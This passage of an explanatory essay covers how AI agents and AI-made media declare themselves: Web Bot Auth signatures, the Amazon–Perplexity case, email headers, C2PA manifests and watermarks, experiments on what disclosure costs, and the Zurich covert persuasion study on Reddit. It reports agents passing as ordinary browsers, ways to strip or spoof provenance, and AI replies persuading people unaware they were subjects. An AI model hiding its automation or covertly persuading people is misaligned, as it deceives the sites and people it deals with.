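"@authority" stands for the site's name, harbour.example, and the signature is valid for five minutes. A scraper can copy the line that names agent.example, but it doesn't have agent.example's private key. If it signs with its own key, the check fails because agent.example doesn't publish that key. The scraper could publish the key on its own website, but it would then be identifying itself as that website.

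A signature that covers only the site's name works for any page on that site until it expires, so anyone who intercepts it can reuse it there. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, and advise signing the page's path too for tighter protection. The required signature also leaves out the body of the request, where a shopping agent would usually put the details of an order. A shop could therefore verify that an agent's operator had signed a request, but couldn't prove from the signature what the agent ordered. An agent can make the order's contents provable by signing a digest of the body, but the draft doesn't require it to.

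The signature identifies the service, not the user. When an agent works through a browser hosted by another company, both can sign. The signatures then show that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not whether the agent or the user authorised the browser to act. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defines a "signed agent" as one that an end user generally directs, but the signature comes from the infrastructure or browsing platform. A site's operator can therefore tell which company's machine placed an order, but has to rely on that company for information about the customer.

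### Agents that stay silent

Web Bot Auth gives a site no way to distinguish an unsigned agent that calls itself Chrome from a person using Chrome. Meunier and Major state that a site learns nothing about the sender from a missing signature, and that their protocol is for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon its address and start again under a new one.

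The rule that a missing signature means nothing is a little too strong, because a missing signature, like a missing bot label, gives a site some information. But people's browsers don't sign requests either, so an agent that hides its identity can still blend in with many human visitors. A site that refused every unsigned request would turn away nearly all of them.

Signatures give incomplete protection against spoofing while operators sign only some of their requests. Google's *Changelog* dates its instructions for verifying signatures to May 2026. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that the company signs a subset of Google-Agent's requests, and advises sites to keep checking IP addresses as well. An unsigned request in Google-Agent's name may therefore be genuine. Sites can rely on signatures alone to catch every impostor only once the operator signs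 all its requests and sites know that it does.

*Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the security company DataDome noticed signatures on a small number of requests from Meta's Muse agent, starting around 12 October 2026. Meta had not announced the signatures.

Web Bot Auth is a draft that an IETF working group published in September 2026 and intends to make a standard. The draft expires in March 2027 unless the group replaces it. It leaves delegation, the question of whom an agent acts for and with what authority, to later documents. Cloudflare announced a coalition in November to take that question to standards bodies, but Rijo notes that the company did not name the members.

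### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity tested whether an agent has to identify itself. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. The dispute became public in November 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). Amazon had threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent, and its complaint accused Perplexity of disguising the agent's visits as ordinary Chrome browsing.

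Amazon argued that a business that buys on a customer's behalf should do so openly and let the seller decide whether to take part. It pointed out that food delivery apps deal openly with restaurants, and travel agencies with airlines. Perplexity replied that Comet acts as the user and has the user's permissions. On that view, there is no separate visitor to identify. Perplexity had used a similar argument to defend fetching pages that robots.txt disallows, saying that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant".

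That comparison doesn't clearly favour Perplexity. A human assistant who phones a restaurant usually says whom the booking is for, so the staff know they aren't talking to the guest. But an assistant buying batteries doesn't tell the cashier that they're shopping for someone else, and shops don't expect them to.

In March 2026 a federal district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. The judge found that Amazon was likely to show that Perplexity's Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the court thought Amazon unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" Amazon's servers in breach of computer hacking laws. The court reasoned that the user,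 not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent, according to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026). The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). So the injunction remains lifted, but the appeal did not end the lawsuit.

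Perplexity has so far won its argument that the user is the visitor. But the ruling concerned access, and a court could accept that argument and still object to the software giving a misleading name. Rijo warns retailers that no statute lets them bar agent traffic, which goes too far because the ruling was preliminary and concerned only hacking laws. Amazon may still try to block Comet by technical means.

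It is also unclear how far the reasoning extends. Comet is a browser on the user's own computer, so it is fairly natural to say that the user is the one visiting Amazon. A dot browses from a computer that OpenAI runs, possibly while its user is asleep. Cloudflare's paper on agents treats the two arrangements separately, and a court might do the same.

### When declaring means being blocked

The case against declaring is that if Comet had identified itself, Amazon could have blocked it immediately. In the condition B + qF > C, C is then the agent's entire usefulness on that site. The August ruling also lowered F, because an undeclared shopping agent now carries less legal risk under hacking law, at least in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers.

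Slides about Google's bot-detection tool reCAPTCHA, presented at an IETF meeting, explain that anti-abuse systems look for automation because it so often accompanies abuse, which makes agents "guilty by association". They argue that agents will need special treatment to succeed, and that the incentives are aligned because sites want customers even when they come through an agent. That is true of a small shop, but less so of a news site that depends on advertising or of Amazon, which has its own shopping assistant.

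The reply is that sites may choose whom they serve. A retailer pays for its servers and handles disputed orders, so it can reasonably refuse a service that makes either more expensive, and customers who want to use an agent can shop elsewhere. An agent that hides its identity prevents the retailer from choosing whether to serve it.

This argument is persuasive for most sites, but weaker when a site is so large that customers have few alternatives, or when a person with a disability cannot use the site without an agent. Even then, letting agents use a false name is a poor remedy, because it helps careless agents as much as careful ones and the retailer cannot tell which agent caused a problem. A rule limiting when dominant sites could refuse declared agents would deal with the unfair refusals without rewarding agents that disguise themselves.

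Better tools could also reduce the disadvantages of declaring an agent. If thousands of people use the same agent and a few of them commit fraud, a site that sees only the agent's name may block everyone. Rijo reports that Cloudflare now offers sites a "Hashed User ID", which lets them act against one abusive user of a shared agent while admitting the rest. This reduces the disadvantage for honest users, but Cloudflare also blocks agents on pages with advertisements, which increases it for agents that read the news.

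Cloudflare expects sites to lose the option of blocking agents altogether as agent traffic grows, but it gives no figure for that traffic. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that automated traffic makes up more than half of what reaches its customers' sites, but this total includes more than personal agents. Cloudflare sells tools for managing agents, so it benefits if sites believe they must admit them.

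### Email's automatic-reply header

Operators of automatic email systems have had their own reason to declare automation for much longer, which is to prevent reply loops. If two people both set up automatic replies before going on holiday, a message from one to the other could start the two programs answering each other until a mailbox fills up.

Keith Moore's *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, which the IETF published as RFC 3834 in 2004, addresses this with a header field called Auto-Submitted. A holiday notice carries this line:

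```text
Auto-Submitted: auto-replied
```

An automatic message that isn't a response to another email, such as a nightly backup report, has the value "auto-generated" in its Auto-Submitted field. The value "no" means that a person sent the message. Software that answers email automatically should not reply to a message with any value other than "no", so an exchange between two such programs stops after the first automatic reply.

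Here B is the operator's protection from a flood of email, and C is close to zero because nobody minds that a holiday notice is automatic. Declaring is therefore worthwhile even if F is zero. The header is meant for another program, so it works without any person seeing it. A spammer also gains nothing by adding the header falsely.

The header covers some agent-written email but not all of it. The RFC, which predates language models that write letters, bases the field on whether a person or an automatic process originated the message. If an agent answers an email overnight on its own, the reply is "auto-replied", while an unprompted reminder is "auto-generated". The tester's invoice is less clear, but it probably counts as sent by a person because he approved it before it went out. An email that somebody copies from a chatbot and sends by hand falls outside the definition, even if they wrote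 almost none of it.

Even where the header fits, the agent's user has a reason to leave it out, since it can prevent a reply. Unlike a holiday notice, a message to arrange a meeting needs an answer. If the recipient also uses an agent that follows the RFC, that agent will not reply to the marked message and the negotiation will end. A customer service system that ignores automated email might likewise discard a complaint. Most email programs don't display the header, so the user would run these risks without the human recipient learning that an agent wrote the message.

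The format allows new values, so the IETF could define one to show that an agent sent the message and that replies are welcome. Two agents could then declare themselves and keep corresponding, but they would need another limit, such as a maximum number of messages, to keep them from replying to each other forever.

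## C2PA manifests on images and video

Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other companies formed the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in 2021. Its standard defines the manifest, a signed record of a media file's origin and history. The public knows these manifests as Content Credentials. C2PA puts the manifest in the file because a picture or video may pass between strangers for years.

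Cameras and AI generators both attach manifests. Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to do so in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). OpenAI followed in 2024 with images from its DALL·E 3 model, and Google, Adobe and Microsoft now mark their generators' output too. A generator's manifest is a self-declaration of automation, while a camera's manifest lets a photographer show that a picture was taken with a camera, which is closer to the proof of humanity that unravelling would require.

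### What a manifest contains

A manifest is built from assertions, each of which is a statement about the file, such as which tool created it or what somebody later changed. A claim lists the assertions, and a digital signature protects the claim. The main assertion for an invented AI video of a wave breaking over a harbour wall might look like this, with the last value shortened:

```json
{
  "action": "c2pa.created",
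  "when": "2026-11-03T09:15:00Z",
  "softwareAgent": { "name": "ExampleVideo" },
  "digitalSourceType": "trainedAlgorithmicMedia"
}
```

According to C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), the value "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" means a trained model made the whole work. Another value covers a photograph altered with AI, and "humanEdits" covers changes made by a person. A bot flag can't record these distinctions. Other assertions can name the model, record the prompt or mark the part of a picture that AI changed. If someone edits an image or video in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new manifest that points back to the old one.

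Another assertion ties the manifest to the file with a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if even one pixel does. If someone moved the manifest to another video, the mismatched hash would reveal it. C2PA calls this a hard binding and requires exactly one in every standard manifest.

The tool then signs the claim with a private key, much as an AI agent signs its web requests. A certificate from a recognised authority links the matching public key to the signer. The reader's software, called a validator, recalculates the hash, checks the signature and checks whether the certificate comes from a trusted authority.

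### What the signature proves

A valid signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true. If a company signed a manifest attributing an AI video to a human, the manifest would pass every check. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), notes that trust in the content depends on how far the reader trusts the signer. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a signature also cannot reveal events that nobody recorded.

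According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, C2PA now allows only hardware and software to sign manifests, and publishers add their names through a separate signed statement. The wave clip's manifest would therefore identify the company behind the generator but not the person who wrote the prompt.

The C2PA standard lets tools leave some data out of the hash so that people can later remove private details, but this also lets anyone rewrite that data. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, changed the location stored in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro. A validator reported no problem and displayed the false location.

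### From the generator to a repost

An exact copy of the wave clip keeps the manifest, but not every way of saving a file makes an exact copy. *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (Mantzarlis, 2025) found that saving an AI video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere removed the metadata, as did cropping.

If the clip still has its manifest, the platform's best chance to read it is at upload, because the platform will usually re-encode the video next, compressing it for different screens and connections. Re-encoding changes the file's data even if the picture looks the same, so the hash in the old manifest no longer matches, and keeping that manifest would make an innocent video look tampered with. The platform could instead sign a new manifest that records the re-encoding and refers to the original, but most platforms drop the manifest.

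A screenshot or screen recording is a new file made from the pixels on display. The manifest isn't stored in those pixels, so the new file lacks it. A visible mark, such as the logo OpenAI put on clips from its video app Sora in 2025, might survive, though services for removing that logo soon appeared.

The viewer then reposts the clip. If they use the platform's share button, other people see the platform's copy with whatever label it already has. If they upload their screen recording as a new post, the file has no manifest for any platform to read.

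A platform could still recognise the clip as a copy of something it had already labelled. But Euronews (2025) reports that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, criticised Meta for not labelling every instance of the same manipulated media, calling this "incoherent and unjustifiable".

### Testing the platforms

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), The Washington Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that it had a manifest identifying it as AI-generated, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the manifest. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, in a description they had to click to see. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

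This clip shows that a platform can label a video as AI-generated without keeping its manifest, though one clip is not enough to tell how often a platform labels AI videos. Before discarding the manifest, YouTube presumably read it or some other signal.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test in the same year. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos made with its own tool but no other AI videos, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

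In March 2026 Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram improved. Google had also become more consistent about attaching manifests, which may explain part of the improvement.

IPTC's analysis helps explain these results. Google and OpenAI put the AI declaration in a C2PA manifest, while Meta puts the same value in an unsigned metadata field that IPTC defined for photographs. A platform has to check both places to find every declaration.

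| Platform | AI content labelled | Reads C2PA manifests? | Reads the ordinary field? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Yes | No |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's, but not Google's | Yes |
| YouTube | About 50% | At least OpenAI's | No |
| TikTok | About 33% | Yes, according to IPTC | No |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Apparently not | Yes |

LinkedIn and Pinterest both scored 67%, but they recognised different companies' content. LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, while Pinterest recognised content from OpenAI and Meta but not Google. Their scores fit this pattern if each company's tools made about a third of the files. A platform that combined their methods might have labelled nearly everything.

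Instagram labelled 15 of its 105 images, fewer than its choice of field can explain. If a third of the 105 came from Meta's tools, it could have labelled about 35 by reading the ordinary field alone.

### Lost or ignored?

A file can keep its metadata and still go unlabelled. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all of OpenAI's content in the March audit, so OpenAI's manifests could evidently reach a platform intact. Instagram's failure to label such content looks like a decision not to read manifests. Pinterest read them, but its software couldn't interpret the more complex version that Google used.

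Some files probably lost their metadata on the way to the platform. Indicator found that the device used for the upload affected whether a post got a label, which fits Mantzarlis's experience with the laptop. The published results don't show how many failures had this cause.

Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read manifests but sometimes use the data only internally.

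Without automatic labels, disclosure depends on whoever uploads the video. For *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, Kuipers (2025) collected more than 12,000 videos with AI-related hashtags from TikTok and YouTube Shorts. Creators had added most of the labels on TikTok, and the platform appeared to have applied very few. YouTube didn't distinguish its own labels from creators' and put most of them in the expanded description. Tubefilter has since reported that YouTube is making its AI labels easier to read and applying them automatically.

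These failures need different remedies. If platforms look in the wrong field, generators can write the declaration in both places, as IPTC recommends. This would take almost no effort and could have helped with much of the content that platforms missed in March. If the metadata is gone, the reader needs another way to find it.

### Recovering a lost manifest

C2PA's solution is to keep a copy of the manifest in an online registry and link the picture to it. This link, called a soft binding, can be an invisible watermark or a fingerprint.

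An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny pixel changes that can encode a number. If the wave clip's number is 48213, a reader who has only a screen recording can run it through a decoder, get 48213 and look up the manifest stored under that number in the registry.

A fingerprint is a rough mathematical summary of how the clip looks. The registry stores it, and the file stays unchanged. The reader's software calculates a fingerprint of the screen recording and searches the registry for the closest match. Slight compression or cropping should change the fingerprint only a little, but would change the hash completely.

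The NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), written with agencies from Australia, Canada and Britain, recommends using a watermark and a fingerprint alongside the manifest, a combination known as Durable Content Credentials. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials* calls it "the solution to the metadata stripping problem".

Watermarking is only a partial solution. The generator has to add the watermark, so an operator who wants to hide AI use will leave it out. Viewers also need a decoder to detect it, and a public decoder helps attackers, who can keep altering a video until the watermark is no longer detected. Young and colleagues therefore recommend safeguards, such as using several watermarks, before making a decoder public. Indicator notes that some websites already claim to remove SynthID, Google's watermark.

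Matching a fingerprint requires searching the whole registry, which takes more computation as the registry grows, and the match is approximate. Young and colleagues conclude that fingerprints cannot support high-confidence results and are best kept for manual investigations. They prefer a watermark that leads to a securely signed manifest, but say that researchers still need to work out how to run the registries, including whether to have one central collection or many.

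OpenAI already uses a simpler system. It added the SynthID watermark to its images in May 2026, according to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). OpenAI describes the watermark as a backup signal that an image came from its tools, not as a way to retrieve the full manifest. It also released a public checker that looks for both the watermark and the manifest. If the checker finds neither, it doesn't report that the image came from elsewhere, because someone may have removed them. OpenAI currently lists only images, audio and PDFs as supported files, so a reader couldn't rely on the checker to identify the wave clip.

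Readers also have to know which company's detector to try. In August 2026, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reported a survey of 13 companies, conducted with the human rights group WITNESS. Seven seemed to have no dedicated public detector. Among the rest, only one detector identified all the test images from its own company's generator.

Better watermarks won't help viewers if platforms ignore them too. A platform that doesn't act on a manifest it receives has no obvious reason to search a registry for a missing one.

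### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

An image's manifest and its watermark can contradict each other. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), Nemecek, He and colleagues gave 500 AI-generated images an invisible watermark that identified them as synthetic. They then attached validly signed manifests that mentioned only an ordinary photo edit. Content Credentials Verify, a public validator, presented one of these images as edited by a human and did not mention AI. Its only warning was that it didn't recognise the issuer of the researchers' certificate.

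The standard does not require signers to declare that an image came from AI, so the researchers did not have to break any cryptography. The same contradiction could arise without any intent to deceive if someone opened a watermarked AI image in an editing program, adjusted the colours and exported it with a manifest that records only the adjustment.

Nemecek and colleagues propose that validators read both the manifest and the watermark and flag any contradiction. Their method classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including copies they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. This result mainly reflects the durability of the one watermark they tested, because comparing the two signals is easy once the software has read both correctly. A weaker watermark might not survive such edits, which would leave validators with only the misleading manifest.

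OpenAI's *Content provenance* describes a service that gives developers the manifest and watermark results separately, without an overall verdict. This is sensible because a conflict between the two doesn't show which one is wrong. Researchers have shown that attackers can transplant some watermarks, which could make a genuine photograph look synthetic. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* treats disagreement between the signals as a reason for a person to investigate.

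### Nikon's revoked certificates

Forgers have more reason to fake a camera's manifest than an AI generator's. A fake camera manifest helps someone pass off an AI image as a photograph, which may deceive a newspaper or a court, whereas a false AI declaration is useful mainly for discrediting a genuine picture.

In September 2025 the photographer Adam Horshack showed that Nikon's Z6 III could sign images it had not captured. The flaw involved the camera's multiple-exposure function, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. Nikon suspended its authentication service and said it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports.

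Revocation works only if validators check for it. Golaszewski and colleagues found that months after Nikon revoked the camera's certificate, Adobe's validator still reported the signature on a forged image as valid. Another validator reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. The standard makes the check optional to protect privacy, since asking an authority about a certificate can reveal something about what the reader is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that downloading a list of revoked certificates would protect privacy better, but C2PA forbids this method.

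Certificates also expire. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Golaszewski and colleagues call C2PA promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

These problems are less serious when a generator declares its own output. A social network doesn't need conclusive proof to display "made with AI". Such a declaration is usually true, even in an unsigned field, because few people have a reason to fake one.

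### Why platforms drop what generators attach

Google and Meta both make AI generators, run platforms and sit on C2PA's steering committee, so ignorance of the standard can't explain the gap. Companies have different incentives when they make generators than when they run platforms.

For a generator, the cost C of adding a manifest is small because software writes it automatically and most viewers never see it. The benefit B includes goodwill from governments. Mantzarlis describes a "grand bargain" in which AI companies may release general-purpose tools if they invest in transparency. Another possible benefit, according to the NSA's guidance, is that marked images are easier to keep out of future models' training data, where AI-generated material can degrade the results.

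Platforms have more work for a less certain return. They have to interpret different versions of the standard, preserve or replace manifests when they re-encode files, and decide what to show users. IPTC argues that platforms would gain automatic labels, better evidence for moderators and more trust from their audiences. But much of the benefit of keeping a manifest goes to people who later find the file elsewhere.

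Privacy is the best reason for removing metadata. In his blog post *C2PA Investigations* (2025), the software developer Tim Bray calls privacy "a key issue" on social media. He supports C2PA but had trouble finding a photo online that still had its credentials, because social networks and professional publishing software routinely strip metadata.

Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, describes a scenario from a WITNESS report in which a documentary filmmaker wants to send reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously. Her C2PA-enabled software asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it, which raises the concern that the footage could identify her even though she never used AI.

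The companies have given vaguer explanations. Google told The Washington Post that adoption "will take time". Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute Indicator's first audit and said AI labelling was a work in progress.

C2PA's executive chair, Andrew Jenks, responded to the Post's findings by saying that users must have access to information about how content was made and that the industry had to keep improving. Parsons expected more platforms to start displaying the data. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms could implement C2PA tomorrow and "simply need the will to prioritize it".

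Quinn is probably right about labels. Privacy justifies removing a filmmaker's name or location, but not hiding that a video came from an AI generator. A platform can read that one value when it receives the file, display a label and discard everything else. Keeping the whole manifest safely is harder. Young and colleagues want platforms to let users download it in full, which would help investigators but could expose people like the filmmaker unless the platform first removed identifying details. California has passed a law requiring large platforms to make provenance information available, so some will have to settle these questions soon.

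Whether a missing manifest is grounds for suspicion also depends on whether platforms preserve manifests. IPTC hopes that a missing manifest will one day be enough to suggest that content may be untrustworthy. The NSA and its partners warn against this inference because people may withhold information for legitimate reasons. The Post's test supports the warning. If a platform removes the manifest from every file, viewers cannot use a missing manifest to distinguish genuine photographs from AI images.

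## Experiments on what disclosure costs

The operator of an AI image generator loses little by attaching a manifest that few viewers see. When people do notice a declaration, an operator can lose sales, trust or attention. This loss is C in the condition B + qF > C. Researchers have estimated it by presenting the same caller, text or picture with and without disclosing that a machine was involved.

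### Sales calls and a cooperation game

The largest estimated drop in sales from disclosure comes from a field experiment on telephone selling. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo and colleagues, 2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a highly structured call from either a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When customers were told at the start that the caller was a chatbot, purchases fell by about 80%. A declared chatbot would therefore have sold slightly less than an inexperienced worker.

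Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as capable as the ones that had passed for human. Disclosure reduced sales less among customers who had used AI before, and also when it came late. But late disclosure has a smaller effect partly because it is less honest, since the customer has already listened to the sales pitch believing the chatbot was human.

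In the same year, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues tested how disclosure affects cooperation in a game (*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*). They recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate, but each is tempted to exploit the other. About half the participants played against a person and the rest against a learning algorithm called S++. The researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and misled the others, so that they could separate the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of what participants were told.

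People cooperated with the S++ algorithm in 46% of rounds and with humans in 41%, because S++ rewarded cooperation and tentatively forgave lapses. But participants cooperated less with any partner they believed to be a bot, including humans whom the researchers had mislabelled. Disclosure reduced cooperation with the algorithm by about ten percentage points, or roughly a fifth, which eliminated its advantage over humans. The gap was absent in the first round, appeared by the second, and did not close over 50 rounds. Telling 190 people that they would probably do better if they treated the bot like a human had no visible effect.

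Neither study used a modern language model. Later experiments with AI-generated content mostly find that disclosure has a negative effect too, but a much smaller one, and some find none. But most test a label on a finished text, image or video, so they can't show whether a modern voice agent would still lose four in five sales after disclosing that it is automated. Customers are more used to AI now, and Luo and colleagues' findings suggest that this should reduce the loss.

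### Disclosing or being found out

*Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. In every experiment, participants had less trust in people who disclosed that they had used AI, even when the participants were comfortable with technology.

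*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when people said that AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had checked the output.

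Schilke and Reimann also found that people lost the most trust when someone else exposed their AI use, and they suggest that disclosing it may therefore be the better policy. But this comparison leaves out people who hide their AI use and never get caught, who lose no trust.

Disclosure preserves more trust on average only if qF > C, where q is the chance of being caught, F is now the trust lost through exposure and C is the trust lost by disclosing. The designer loses 20% by disclosing. If exposure would reduce trust by 40%, disclosure is the better choice once the chance of being caught exceeds 50%. If exposure would reduce trust by 25%, that chance has to exceed 80%. Even if exposure destroyed all trust, the chance would have to exceed 20%. The choice therefore depends heavily on the size of the exposure penalty, which the published accounts rank above the disclosure penalty without giving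 a figure.

These calculations leave out conscience and any rule that requires disclosure. They also equate trust with income, but a designer whose clients trust them 20% less may not lose 20% of those clients. Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the penalty will last as AI becomes more common.

### Likes and attention

The largest set of field data on labelled posts comes from TikTok. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026) analysed 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*. Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* reports that posts with an AI disclosure got 7% to 8% fewer likes than comparable posts without one, and about 7% less engagement overall.

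Creators chose whether to disclose, so some of the gap may exist because viewers liked the AI videos themselves less, regardless of the label. The researchers therefore also ran eight preregistered experiments and concluded that disclosure itself reduces engagement. The finding may not extend to accounts whose followers come for AI content.

An experiment with identical posts had the same result. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* describes work by Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer in which engagement fell whenever a label attributed the content to AI. The fall was substantial for content labelled as fully AI-generated and significantly smaller for content labelled as AI-enhanced. Labels that distinguish the two, as C2PA's vocabulary does, would therefore reduce the engagement people lose by disclosing that they used AI only to improve their own work.

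In some studies, disclosure attracted attention. Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes one in which telling viewers that AI had made a short video increased engagement but lowered their opinion of its quality. In JAR Inside the Research Podcast's *When “AI” in an Ad Helps… and When It Hurts*, Hanson, Carlson and Pressler discuss four advertising studies in which obvious AI use raised engagement. The AI use could be obvious from a disclosure or from pictures that looked AI-made, so disclosure may not have caused the increase. Engagement is also a poor measure of approval, since people comment on things they dislike.

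The wording of a label also affects how much it puts people off. In two experiments with 760 people, Gong, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that ambiguous AI labels made people avoid content more than clear labels or no label did. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises work by Li and Lu, who tested explanations for AI-generated news images. Readers responded better when the publisher said it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it said it had done so to save money, but even then they trusted the organisation less than when it used photographs.

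### Belief in labelled and unlabelled items

A label can also make people doubt what a post claims. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested this on a probability sample of British adults, which represents the population better than the volunteer panels in most such research. Half saw a text labelled as AI-generated and half saw it unlabelled. The label reduced perceived accuracy but had limited effects on the other outcomes. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite another experiment that found no significant effect on perceived accuracy, credibility or willingness to share.

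People can be persuaded by a text even if they doubt it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested AI-written messages on four little-debated policies, such as geoengineering and salaries for college athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about its author. The study measured their support for the policy before and after reading. The AI label did not make the messages less persuasive, at least for a single message on a subject where few readers had firm opinions.

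Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested whether labels also change how people see unlabelled images. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 imitation posts and asked whether the event in each picture had really happened. Six pictures were generated or altered with AI, and six were genuine news photographs. A control group saw no labels. For everyone else, three of the six AI pictures were labelled "AI-generated" in one group and "Misleading" in another.

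The "AI-generated" label reduced belief in a picture by 0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.27 standard deviations. The "misleading" label reduced it by almost exactly the same amount. Among people who had seen labels, belief in unlabelled pictures rose by 0.019. The rise was 0.024 for genuine photographs and a statistically insignificant 0.011 for unlabelled AI pictures, but the study was too small to establish whether the rise differed between the two kinds of picture.

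Most of the measured spillover made people more accurate, because the photographs they trusted more were genuine. But in the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, the same inference made false claims seem more credible.

The figures also allow a rough check on whether incomplete labelling does more harm than good. If each unlabelled AI picture gains 0.011 in belief and each labelled one loses 0.091, labels reduce total belief in AI pictures as long as there are no more than about eight unlabelled pictures for each labelled one. Instagram, which labelled 14% of test images in Indicator's 2026 audit, had about six. If the true spillover to unlabelled pictures is the overall average of 0.019, the limit drops to about five, and Instagram's labels would increase total belief. The other platforms in the audit are within the limit on either figure. This calculation assumes that the spillover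 stays the same however many labels people see, which may not be true.

### The r/changemyview experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were taking part. They used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta".

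*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' anonymous draft, explains the procedure. They randomly assigned each post to one of three treatments:

- Generic: language models saw only the post.
- Personalised: the models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from up to 100 earlier posts and comments.
- Community aligned: a model trained on comments that had won deltas wrote the reply.

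The system produced 16 candidate replies, and a language model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content, and an account posted it after a delay, typically about 15 minutes.

| Comments | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% |
| Community-aligned AI | 9.0% |
| Human baseline | 2.7% |

Personalising the replies, the most intrusive part of the design, did not make them significantly more persuasive than the generic ones. The comparison with humans is striking but rough. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded more than half because the posts were later deleted, which left 478. If posters who weren't persuaded were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's rates are too high. The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025) adds that some of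 the supposedly human comments may have been written with AI help.

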